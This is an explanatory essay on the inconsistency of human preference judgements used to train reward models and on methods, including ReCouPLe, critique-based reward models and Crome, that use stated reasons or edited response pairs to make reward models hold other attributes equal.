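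This is a logic of preference in a different sense from von Wright's or Doyle and Wellman's. Its basic statements compare two complete responses, so there are no partial descriptions to interpret and no lifting is needed. Like a pairwise label, the formula can't express which feature mattered or what the annotator held equal. "Valid" also refers to what the model is likely to produce, not what anyone considers good.

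Richardson and colleagues note that earlier logics, including Jeffrey's, usually express a preference as an inequality between the scores of two formulas. Their core formula is instead an implication, which matters when preferences conflict. If annotators choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, the three implications are all true when the model counts either all three responses or none of them as valid. In von Wright's logic, the three corresponding statements cannot all be true.

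## How inconsistent are human comparisons, and what does the logic explain?

Cycles are only one form of inconsistency in human feedback. An annotator may also choose x over y on Monday and y over x on Thursday, and two annotators may disagree about the same pair. The Bradley–Terry model represents all of this inconsistency as chance. In preference logic, some of it may instead come from consistent reasons that favor different options. To judge whether this is right, we need to know how often each form occurs and for which pairs.

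### The same person, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their own choices. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and facts about themselves. For each question, a language model wrote one response using those facts and one without them. The participant then rated one response "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or rated the two "about the same". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

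| First answer | Same response preferred again | Share | Implied chance of picking the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| all | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

The last column treats each repeat as a choice between two responses. If someone picks their favourite with probability p each time, two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a p of 80% corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4. So a person can contradict themselves on about a third of repeated pairs and still fit the model perfectly.

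The same 68% could come from someone who has a fixed preference on 36% of the pairs and guesses on the other 64%, which makes most of their labels worthless. A third round of answers wouldn't separate the two cases, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. A fourth round would begin to separate them, because all four answers would match 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second.

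These figures are rough because they come from only 75 comparisons. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and the difference between "much" and "slightly" could be chance. Some of the 24 mismatches may also be changes to "about the same" rather than reversals. The pairs were also unusual because the researchers used a language model to choose the 15 pairs per participant, out of 100, that differed most because of the personal facts. Because of this result, they dropped the "slightly better" pairs from their experiments, which left 291 of 673 preferences.

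### Different people, the same pair

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, counting ties as a separate answer. Jha then compared experts with crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally and so had a single answer to compare. The groups still gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and one group called a tie on the other 14.4%.

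Chance alone could produce the 9.2%, so it doesn't establish that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. If all four annotators were interchangeable, never called a tie, and each picked the same favourite 80% of the time, the two groups would contradict each other on 11% of the pairs where both were unanimous. Jha has better evidence of a systematic difference from another test, in which three language models acting as judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

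Both groups' labels rank the six models in the same order, because most disagreements cancel out in the averages. A reward model can't rely on this as much, because it learns from individual labels.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement with a set of carefully verified labels. The annotators who made those labels could use search engines and language models, and followed a written guideline for each pair. People working without language models matched the verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. On objective pairs, such as those that depend on a fact or on whether code works, most of the disagreement is presumably error. Agreement was only 5 points lower on subjective pairs, but this gap may understate differences in taste, because the guidelines told the annotators which qualities to look for.

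### Answers without a preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many of them seemed to have no opinion and to be answering out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the data used to train reward models also contain non-attitudes. Most research on disagreement is about how to combine people's preferences, but they say we should first check whether an annotator has a preference and whether the task captures it.

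They looked for people who had scored the same thing twice. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, they found 44 cases in which someone gave an identical reply to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted the cases into four types:

| Type | Example from one annotator | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | a standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
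| Constructed preference | a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | a reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | a reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 2% |

People form a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out. The same person could find the neutral reply about West balanced on one day and evasive on another. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when an annotator doesn't read the reply properly.

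The percentages depend on the researchers' judgement, because they classified a case as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a plausible reason to prefer one score to another. The percentages are also based on scores for single replies, which change more easily than comparisons. Someone who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next may be using the scale differently, and might still always prefer the greeting to a reply that repeats the prompt.

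Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the combined labels in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests to an AI system are. For each annotator, they measured how much ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They split the annotators at the median of this measure, repeatedly drew groups of five, and called a request harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. Removing the less consistent half changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators also gave ratings about 13 points higher on average.

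Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators were systematically more lenient. They argue that a statistical model allowing for some annotators being noisier than others would not explain this, because ordinary noise should raise some ratings and lower others. However, their measure may count annotators as inconsistent for making careful distinctions, since someone who gives mild privacy requests 10 points and serious ones 90 has ratings that vary a lot within the theme. Part of the effect may also come from using a smaller and different set of people. In an appendix, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

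Age, education, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. The theme explained over four times as much of the variation as the annotator's identity did. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by screening out a few careless annotators.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) provides more direct evidence that people can defend a choice without a firm preference. Fifty annotators compared AI responses, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one before asking about the choice. Even annotators who described the swap in a later questionnaire had missed most of their own swapped trials. Some annotators gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. Others didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so people who fail to notice a swap don't always lack a preference.

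### How common are cycles?

*Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) counted cycles in human judgements of search results. When crowdworkers had to choose between two documents, 96% of triples were transitive after the researchers combined the workers' answers, and about 4% formed cycles. The transitive share ranged from 91% to 100% across search queries. The paper cites an earlier study of single judges in which at least 98% of each judge's triples were transitive.

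A transitivity rate of 96% is weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem, because annotators who tossed coins would be transitive 75% of the time, since only two of the eight ways to answer three comparisons are cycles. But a cycle rate of 4% is also no evidence of cyclic preferences, because someone with a consistent utility function who makes occasional errors can produce even more cycles than that. Suppose such a person chooses x over y 80% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, they then choose x over z 94% of the time, and their three answers form a cycle in 7.5% of cases.

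Comparable figures for people judging chatbot replies are hard to find. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but the cycle rates it reports are for language models acting as judges: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Most of the human labels couldn't have formed cycles, because they come from the vote totals of comments on sites such as Reddit, and one total per comment always gives a transitive ranking. Liu and colleagues say that cycles typically arise from near ties, from subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and from conflicts between groups of annotators, but they don't say how often.

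Ties are much less consistent than choices. When crowdworkers in the search study could call two documents equal, only 75% of triples were transitive. When the first document tied with the second and the second with the third, the first tied with the third only 32% of the time.

Preference logic explains this well. In a preorder that leaves some pairs unranked, being equally good is transitive, but being unranked need not be. Suppose a user has decided only that accurate is better than inaccurate, brief than long, and polite than rude, all else being equal. They can't rank an inaccurate, brief, polite reply against an accurate, long, polite one, or against an accurate, long, rude one. If the only alternative to choosing is "about the same", they will give that answer both times. Yet they clearly prefer the accurate, long, polite reply to the rude version. Their answers look inconsistent only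 because the form records "I can't say" as "equal". Another possible explanation is that differences too small to notice between neighbouring replies can add up to a noticeable one.

### Better in more respects

The three replies from the discussion of conflicting statements show how consistent reasons can produce a cycle of strict preferences. From best to worst, they rank x, y, z on accuracy; y, z, x on brevity; and z, x, y on politeness. Each ranking is transitive, but an annotator who always chooses the reply that is better in more respects will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x. The annotator could give a true reason for each choice and make the same choices a week later. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with features in place of voters. The whole pattern belongs to the cyclic remainder that no set of scores can express.

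The three labels are consistent with the ceteris paribus statements in favour of accuracy, brevity and politeness. Each pair differs in all three features, so none of those statements applies to it. (Ceteris paribus comparisons can also be intransitive, but only when some features can't vary separately.) The labels form a cycle because the annotator counts the features on which a reply is better and ignores how much better it is. Accuracy counts as one feature even if x is correct and y contains a dangerous mistake.

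The rule can produce cycles only if the features have at least three grades. If accuracy, brevity and politeness are all yes-or-no, as in the running example, the reply that wins in more respects is the one with more good qualities. Each reply then has a score from 0 to 3, so cycles can't occur.

Suppose this annotator used finer grades, and the rankings of three replies on the three features were random and independent. Of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, 12 (5.6%) would lead to a cycle. The rate should be lower if good qualities tend to go together. The observed 4% is therefore compatible with both this rule and random error, and we can't tell from a cycle rate alone which is at work.

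Repeating the comparisons can show whether a cycle arose by chance. This annotator would produce the same cycle every time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction. The person in the earlier calculation would produce the same cycle twice in a row for only about one triple in 350. None of the studies above reports this test.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows the same mechanism with benchmark results instead of human labels. It compares language models on three measures at a time, such as correctness, speed and length of output, and ranks one model above another if it does better on two of the three. It found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. But a subject counted if any set of three from the six measures produced even one cycle, so this doesn't mean that most triples of models are cyclic.

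### When different features become salient

Counting respects can explain a stable cycle, but not why someone changes their mind about a pair within three days. A 2013 model by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List can explain such a change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model bases a person's preferences on the properties that are "motivationally salient", meaning those that influence the person's choice at the time.

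The model has two parts. The motivational state M is the set of salient properties, and it can change. The weighing relation ranks combinations of properties, and it stays fixed. Someone in state M considers x at least as good as y exactly when

{P ∈ M : x has P} ≥ {P ∈ M : y has P}

In other words, they list the salient properties of each alternative and compare the two lists. Suppose our user weighs combinations by the usual points, 4 for accuracy, 2 for brevity and 1 for politeness, and compares an accurate, long, rude reply with an inaccurate, brief, polite one:

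| Salient properties | Accurate, long, rude | Inaccurate, brief, polite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy, brevity, politeness | 4 | 3 | accurate reply |
| accuracy, brevity | 4 | 2 | accurate reply |
| brevity, politeness | 0 | 3 | inaccurate reply |
| politeness | 0 | 1 | inaccurate reply |

The user has the same values in every row. They choose the inaccurate reply whenever they are thinking about at least one of the other properties but not about accuracy. This may happen if the mistake is hard to spot, or if they have just read several rude replies.

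The user's choices are transitive as long as the same properties stay salient, so a cycle can occur only if salience changes between comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately built such cycles from responses that already had separate ratings for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. Two criteria can be enough, for example when A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty.

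If salience depends on the pair being compared, perhaps because people notice whichever feature differs most, the cycle will recur whenever the person repeats the comparisons. If salience depends on the occasion, the person will instead reverse some of their choices, as in the three-day study.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, whose repeated choices can also form cycles. It treats the choices as a mixture from several competing rankings and recovers those rankings from the combined data. This shows that the approach can work statistically, but not that human annotators choose this way.

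### Which pairs should people reverse?

The salience model makes a prediction that we can test. If one reply is at least as good as another in every respect, no change in salience can reverse the user's preference, although it can turn it into a tie. Reversals are possible only when each reply is better in some respect. In the running example, this is true of nine pairs:

| Features in which the replies differ | Pairs | Pairs that can reverse |
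|---|---|---|
| one | 12 | 0 |
| two | 12 | 6 |
| three | 4 | 3 |

These are the same nine pairs that the three ceteris paribus statements left unranked. So a user can follow all three statements without exception and still give contradictory labels.

The share of pairs that can reverse is zero when the replies differ in one yes-or-no feature, half when they differ in two, and three quarters when they differ in three. With five, it would be 94%. Real replies usually differ in many ways, so the model implies that people could reverse their choice on almost any ordinary pair, but should be much steadier on pairs that differ in only one feature.

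The Bradley–Terry model makes a different prediction. Compare these two pairs from the running example:

- an accurate, long, polite reply (5 points) and an accurate, long, rude one (4 points)
- an accurate, long, rude reply (4 points) and an inaccurate, brief, polite one (3 points)

The gap is 1 point in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the user will choose the worse reply 27% of the time in each. Under the salience model, the user may reverse the second choice but never the first. The test has to allow "about the same" as an answer. Otherwise, someone who isn't thinking about politeness will have to guess on the first pair, and some of those guesses will look like reversals.

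Current evidence is consistent with this prediction but doesn't test it. Participants in the three-day study often contradicted themselves, even though the researchers had selected pairs with large differences. This makes sense if each response in a pair was better in some respects, for instance if one was more personal and the other more direct. But the researchers didn't count conflicting features and had no matched pairs for comparison.

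Jha's results on MultiPref also suggest that closeness in quality doesn't fully explain disagreement. If people disagreed mainly about near ties, they should disagree less when one response comes from a much better model. Using all the data and a rule for breaking deadlocks, Jha found that experts and crowdworkers differed on 48% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51% from the most unequal ones. However, a weaker model sometimes gives the better response, so the gap between two models is a poor measure of the gap between two responses. Different people may also give features different fixed weights, which would produce disagreement without any change in salience.

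Ghafouri and colleagues recorded whether each case involved conflicting criteria, and the cases they classified as constructed preferences typically did. But they used conflicting criteria to help make that classification, so this can't confirm the prediction. They also coded only the inconsistent cases. A proper test would also code the consistent cases and check whether people change their scores more often when criteria conflict.

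Even a positive result would be inconclusive, because we can make the salience model fit any choice between two replies with different strengths by choosing the salient properties afterwards. To avoid this, researchers would have to influence salience in advance, for example by asking annotators to check for mistakes before only some of the comparisons.

### Order, wording and guesses

Some inconsistency comes from the order of the replies rather than their features. The three language models in Jha's study reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order. Psychologists have found order effects in people too, though these figures don't measure how large they are for human annotators. The salience model would fit the data if we added "appears first" to the list of properties. But the developer wants to know which reply is better, regardless of its position on the screen.

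People's ratings can also change with the wording of a request. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. People rated the two versions more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 points to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Another pair is less clearly equivalent. Both versions ask how to reverse-engineer an app, but only one specifies "without exploiting", so a careful reader might rate them differently.

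The strong, optimistic and pessimistic readings all let us replace a description with a logically equivalent one. True wording effects violate this principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a system by the logician Dirk van Dalen (1974) that gives it up. The system's only axioms about preference are that nothing is better than itself and that "better than" is transitive. Van Dalen called the semantics "irrational". Such a logic can describe someone who rates the two reactor requests differently, but we can't use it to predict which wording they will consider worse or to explain why.

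Guesses are even harder to explain by reasons. Liu and colleagues found many pairs where the user had asked something vague and both responses asked for clarification, differing only in phrasing. They discarded the pairs their annotators couldn't decide on. A preorder can represent such a pair by leaving the two responses unranked, whereas the Bradley–Terry model has to give them equal scores. But if the annotation form requires a choice, a preorder doesn't predict which response the annotator will pick, and the resulting label doesn't show that it was a guess.

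## Can stated reasons and edited pairs make a reward model hold other things equal?

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who always prefers a robot arm that picks up a large red box to one that picks up a small blue box. The annotator wants a box big enough for toys, but a reward model could fit every label using colour alone. It would then favour a small red box over a large blue one, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't correct it. The developer could instead ask the annotator for a reason, such as "the box is large", or create pairs in which only the size differs.

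### Feedback such as "farther from the stove"

An earlier method, from *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), uses comparative phrases instead of labels. A person watches one trajectory, a recording of a robot's movements, and says how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove".

The system first has to learn what such phrases mean. Neural networks turn each trajectory and each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that we can treat as a point or a direction in space. The training examples consist of two trajectories, A and B, and a phrase that describes how B differs from A, whether or not anyone likes the difference. If φ is a trajectory's embedding and ψ the phrase's, the loss is

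−log σ(ψ · (φ(B) − φ(A)))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is small when the step from A to B points in the direction of the phrase. On new examples, the phrase pointed the right way 84.9% of the time in one simulated environment and 82.9% in the other.

To learn what the person wants, the system then takes a comment such as "move farther from the stove" and adds its embedding to the trajectory's. The sum represents an imaginary trajectory that keeps farther from the stove, and the reward function learns to score it above the original. The comparison is ceteris paribus as long as the comment's embedding contains nothing but distance from the stove. If the robots that avoided the stove in the training examples also tended to move slowly, the embedding may contain some slowness too.

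Yang and colleagues also use the phrases the person didn't choose. Someone who could have said "move faster" but mentioned the stove probably cares more about the stove. So the reward function learns to score the imaginary trajectory above those that other phrases would have produced. In simulation, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone.

The assumption is that people ask for the improvement they value most. Suppose the user in the running example receives an inaccurate, long, rude reply and says "make it shorter". The system would correctly infer that the user values brevity more than politeness, but wrongly infer that they value it more than accuracy. The user may not have noticed the mistake. The tests with simulated people couldn't reveal this problem, because a program chose their phrases according to how much they valued each improvement.

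The researchers also tested the method with ten people and a real robot, which had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Typing a phrase took 11.3% less time on average than watching and comparing two trajectories. Participants scored the phrase method 23.9% higher on average in a survey, and they rated the resulting trajectories significantly higher overall. However, eight of them found pairwise comparisons convenient, while only six found phrases convenient. The method also can't handle remarks about objects missing from its first training stage.

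*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) keeps the pairwise label but also lets people explain their choice in writing. A language model matches the explanation to a list of features, such as speed and distance from humans. The system then finds the moments in the trajectory where those features were highest or lowest, and adjusts the reward there. This trains the reward model on the features that mattered to the person, but the model can still also fit the choice using other differences between the trajectories.

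### Splitting the reward along the stated reason

Hwang and colleagues address that problem with a method called ReCouPLe. A language model turns the task description ("pick up the larger cube") into an embedding θ and the annotator's reason ("the cube is larger") into an embedding ψ. Training keeps both fixed and updates only the network that produces φ(τ), the embedding of a trajectory τ. The reward for τ is φ(τ) · θ.

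The method splits each trajectory embedding into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Taking the dot product of each part with θ gives two rewards, r∥ and r⊥, which add up to the total. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. The reason is ψ = (1, 0), and the task is θ = (0.8, 0.6). The chosen trajectory is (3, 1), and the rejected one is (1, −1).

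| Part of the reward | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| along the reason (r∥) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| everything else (r⊥) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| total | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Standard training would be nearly satisfied here, because a total gap of 2.8 already predicts the annotator's choice with 94% probability. But 1.2 points of the gap have nothing to do with the stated reason and may come from colour. ReCouPLe therefore uses three losses:

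- The reason loss applies the Bradley–Terry penalty to r∥ alone, so the stated reason has to explain the choice by itself. In the example, it is −log σ(1.6), or 0.18.
- The equality loss is (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², the squared difference in everything else. In the example, it is 1.44.
- The ratio loss applies when r∥ makes up more than a set share of the reward. It stops the network from moving everything into the part along the reason.

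The equality loss acts as a soft ceteris paribus clause. Doyle and Wellman's definition compares only outcomes that count as equal in other respects. ReCouPLe starts with a pair that the annotator has already compared and trains the model to treat the two trajectories as equal in other respects. The clause is soft because the loss penalizes violations but does not rule them out.

It also differs from the logical versions in that its loss equalises the total value of the other features, so an advantage in one can offset a disadvantage in another. Instead of listing those features, as one would in van Benthem and colleagues' logic, it treats whatever is at right angles to the reason's embedding as "everything else". If the language model gives "large" and "red" similar directions, some of the colour will therefore remain in the part along the reason.

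A more serious difference appears when the two options also differ in other valuable ways. Suppose a user picks an accurate, brief reply over an inaccurate, long one and says "it's brief". On the ceteris paribus reading, "brief is better than long" doesn't apply to this pair, because the replies differ in accuracy. The equality loss still applies, and it is smallest when the reward model gives accuracy no value.

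For such cases, Hwang and colleagues offer a less strict version. If d∥ and d⊥ are the differences in the table's last column, its loss is

−log σ(d∥ − d⊥) − log σ(d∥ + d⊥)

The first term pushes the stated reason to make more difference than everything else, and the second is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty on the total. For any given d∥, the sum is still smallest when d⊥ is zero, but it pulls d⊥ toward zero much more weakly than the equality loss does. In the example, the 1.2-point difference adds 0.20 to this loss, compared with 1.44 to the equality loss. Hwang and colleagues recommend the equality version when a few reasons recur and little else varies, and the inequality version when reasons are more diverse.

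### Separating size from colour

To test the method, Hwang and colleagues simulated a robot arm with a red cube and a blue cube in front of it, and always preferred the trajectory that handled the larger cube. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still scored the preferred trajectory higher. In the table, the models in the first two columns received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers and trained on two tasks. The models in the last two columns received camera images and, except in the first row, trained on four tasks.

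| Training method | Pick (numbers) | Place (numbers) | Pick (images) | Pull (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| labels, one task at a time | 54.0% | 83.0% | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| labels, all tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| labels, plus a separate score for the reason | 62.0% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe, equality version | 82.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality version | 63.3% | 80.7% | 96.0% | 98.7% |

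The model had learned to rely on colour, which was the wrong feature. It scored 100% before the swap but only 5.3% afterwards, when it nearly always preferred the smaller cube, which now had the familiar colour.

The equality version scored highest in most of these tests. But when the models received numbers and trained on four tasks, it scored 86.0% on Pull, below the 90.7% from labels alone.

Removing the equality loss reduced average accuracy on the two swapped tasks from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71% from labels alone. So in this test, most of the benefit came from training the model not only on the stated reason but also on the constraint that nothing else should explain the choice.

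The equality version still reached 78.3% on Pick when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. It did slightly better with sixteen different wordings, including "smaller cube is not picked", than with a single wording, reaching 86.7%. Increasing the labelled pairs per task from 200 to 2,000 raised its accuracy from 73.3% to 91.3%, while training on labels alone improved from 57.3% to only 69.3%.

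Another test measured whether reasons help on a new task. The models learned to judge pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall to a goal, and then had to judge lifting it to a goal with no wall. Labels alone gave 54.7% accuracy, little better than guessing. The equality version reached 66.3% and the inequality version 62.7%, but with only 100 test pairs, the difference between the two could easily be chance. On one of the training tasks, pushing past a wall, both versions did worse than labels alone, by 5 and 7 points.

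The inequality version did better than the equality version when the researchers used several different reasons and made the background colour misleading. After they swapped the backgrounds, the inequality version scored 79.3% and 90.0% on two pushing tasks, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the equality version and 36.7% and 22.7% for labels alone.

All of these experiments ran in simulation, and programs supplied the reasons. In the cube tests, the reason was always true and complete, and even the task description mentioned the larger cube. In the puck tests, a program chose each reason at random, favoring those that contributed more to the preference. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect. They also didn't test the method on chatbot replies, which can differ in many more ways than two cubes.

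### Learning from written critiques

Chatbot researchers have used real people's reasons, but differently. They train generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Developers usually reward such a model whenever its choice matches the human label. But with only two options, it can often choose correctly for a bad reason.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the causes of the French Revolution, in which the human critique points out historical errors in one response. The model picks the right response, but its critique describes both as factually correct and the winner as better structured. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older models, and 44% of those by a specialised reward model with 7 billion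 parameters.

Wang and colleagues used human critiques from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of compared responses. The reward model writes its own critique, and a language model extracts the main points from both critiques and measures how well they match. The reward model gets nothing for a wrong choice, one point for a correct choice, and a bonus if its critique also matches the human's. The human critiques provide information that a language model can't easily supply itself. On 49 examples, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 86% of the time when it could compare the main points with a human critique, and 49% of the time without one.

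Few datasets contain human critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the reward for pairs that have only labels. They compared the full method with the same training without critiques. They report that average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores they list for the full method average only 63.4%, which makes the gain about 2 points. The critiques had a clearer effect when the researchers used the reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot from the critique-trained reward model gave shorter responses, but other language models still preferred it in 52% of comparisons and preferred the other chatbot in 39%.

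Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use more of what the critiques say. They trained reward models on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. From each human critique, a language model extracts the key points that a good critique should cover. A second model learns to write such lists for new pairs, and a third marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the score is

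2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With two matches, one omission and one error, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. The score counts only if the choice is correct, as in Wang and colleagues' method. If every critique the reward model generates leads to the wrong choice, the model revises one using the list of key points.

Li and colleagues compared their method with training on labels alone and with Wang and colleagues' method, using the same data and seven benchmarks:

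| Base model | Labels alone | Wang and colleagues' method | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 70.3% |

The earlier method made almost no difference here, while EnGRICH gained about 3 points. Without the reward for good critiques, the Gemma version's average fell to 68.2%, and the share of correct choices with flawed critiques rose from 17% to 26%. Some of the gain may come from a much stronger language model, which extracted the key points and showed the smaller models how to check them, rather than from the human critiques. But performance improved as the number of human critiques increased from zero to 12,000.

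Neither method makes the reward model hold other things equal. A model can earn the full reward by describing the historical errors correctly while choosing the response because of its length. ReCouPLe's equality loss penalises that kind of mismatch, but neither method has a similar penalty. Their main benchmarks measure agreement with labels, not whether the critique determined the choice.

### Editing one attribute at a time

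A developer can create an edited pair with only one possible reason for choosing one response over the other, instead of asking people to explain their choices. Such pairs also fill gaps in the data. If a chatbot's brief replies are nearly always wrong, an editor can produce brief replies that are right.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a training method based on this idea. For each question, a language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

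Crome also uses pairs that should tie, which it makes by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. If both answers are about the French Revolution and the question is about baking bread, neither is useful, however long or well formatted. The loss for these pairs is smallest when both answers get the same score. This helps correct for imperfect edits. If making an answer clearer also made it longer, the original and edited answers can be paired again under an unrelated question, where the extra length should not raise the score.

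On RewardBench, a set of labelled comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 79.1% with ordinary training and 85.5% with Crome. An earlier method, which created new pairs without targeting particular attributes, scored 83.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over that method came from safety questions, and on difficult chat questions Crome scored lower, at 65.8% compared with 69.2%. A version of Crome that compares two responses directly also did better on 21 of 23 tests in which the researchers changed the text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it. Training on both edited and tied pairs worked better than training on edited pairs alone.

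These pairs express ceteris paribus preferences, but the preferences come from the language model. No user said that the listed attributes matter or that the others don't. The user in the running example gives 2 points for brevity, while Crome's tied pairs train the reward model to ignore length when neither answer is relevant. If the reward model also learns to ignore length when answers are relevant, it won't reflect this user's preference.

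The method also depends on how precisely a language model can edit, and evaluations of reward models suggest that language models often change more than they are asked to. Reber and colleagues rewrote responses twice to measure how features of a response affect a reward model's score. In a test with film reviews, they added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with one. In one case, GPT-4o removed the initial vowel but also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing only those two versions would wrongly attribute the 2-point rise to the vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel made no difference. In another case, the first rewrite changed "my girlfriend" to "an ex-girlfriend", and the second changed that to "my ex-girlfriend".

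A reward model can learn these side effects. If an editor always corrects typos and its version is always preferred, the model may learn to reward correct spelling instead of the intended attribute. Crome is partly protected against this because its rewrites are preferred when they improve an answer and rejected when they make it worse. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the editor's habits should roughly cancel out. A developer could also train on pairs of rewrites of the same answer, as in Reber and colleagues' measurements, so that both versions contain the editor's habits.

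Later methods try to limit the edits themselves. *DynaCF* (2026) replaces free rewriting with simple rules, such as substituting words. It discards any result that differs too much from the original, and in answers about maths or code it checks that details such as numbers stay the same. Such rules are safer for surface features than for attributes such as accuracy, which swapping a few words can't change. *RewardExplainer* (2026) shows the editing model which passages contain the attribute before asking it to add or remove it. Two language models then rate 50 edited pairs from 1 to 10 for how well each edit makes the intended change and preserves the rest. One of these judges, GPT-5 mini, is also the editor, so it may miss errors typical of its own edits.

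Even a perfect editor couldn't shorten the earlier reply with thirty worked examples without removing some of them.

### How reliable are stated reasons?

People may misreport why they chose something. In *Aligning to Illusions*, researchers secretly swapped annotators' chosen responses, and 39 of the 50 annotators noticed none of their four swaps. If an annotator invented a reason for the swapped response and ReCouPLe used it, the reward model would be trained on a feature that played no part in the choice.

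This experiment shows that people can invent reasons without noticing, but not how often they do so when nobody interferes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* came closer to measuring that. Participants repeatedly chose between options with several attributes, then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. Across its studies, the reported weights correlated on average at 0.57 to 0.86 with the weights that best explained the participants' choices. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as chance would predict. Decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their own weights.

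So people have real but imperfect knowledge of their reasons, at least for simple choices in controlled settings. Comparing two long texts may be harder, because annotators first have to work out which attributes are relevant. They also usually write one reason for one choice, rather than weights for a series of choices.

A reason that someone thinks of after choosing can still be useful. An annotator who chose a response for its friendly tone may notice a factual error in the other one while writing the critique. The error didn't cause the choice, but it is a good reason for it, and a developer who wants accurate responses would want to know about it. This may be part of why human critiques improve reward models. Such reasons are less helpful to a developer who wants to learn one person's actual preferences.

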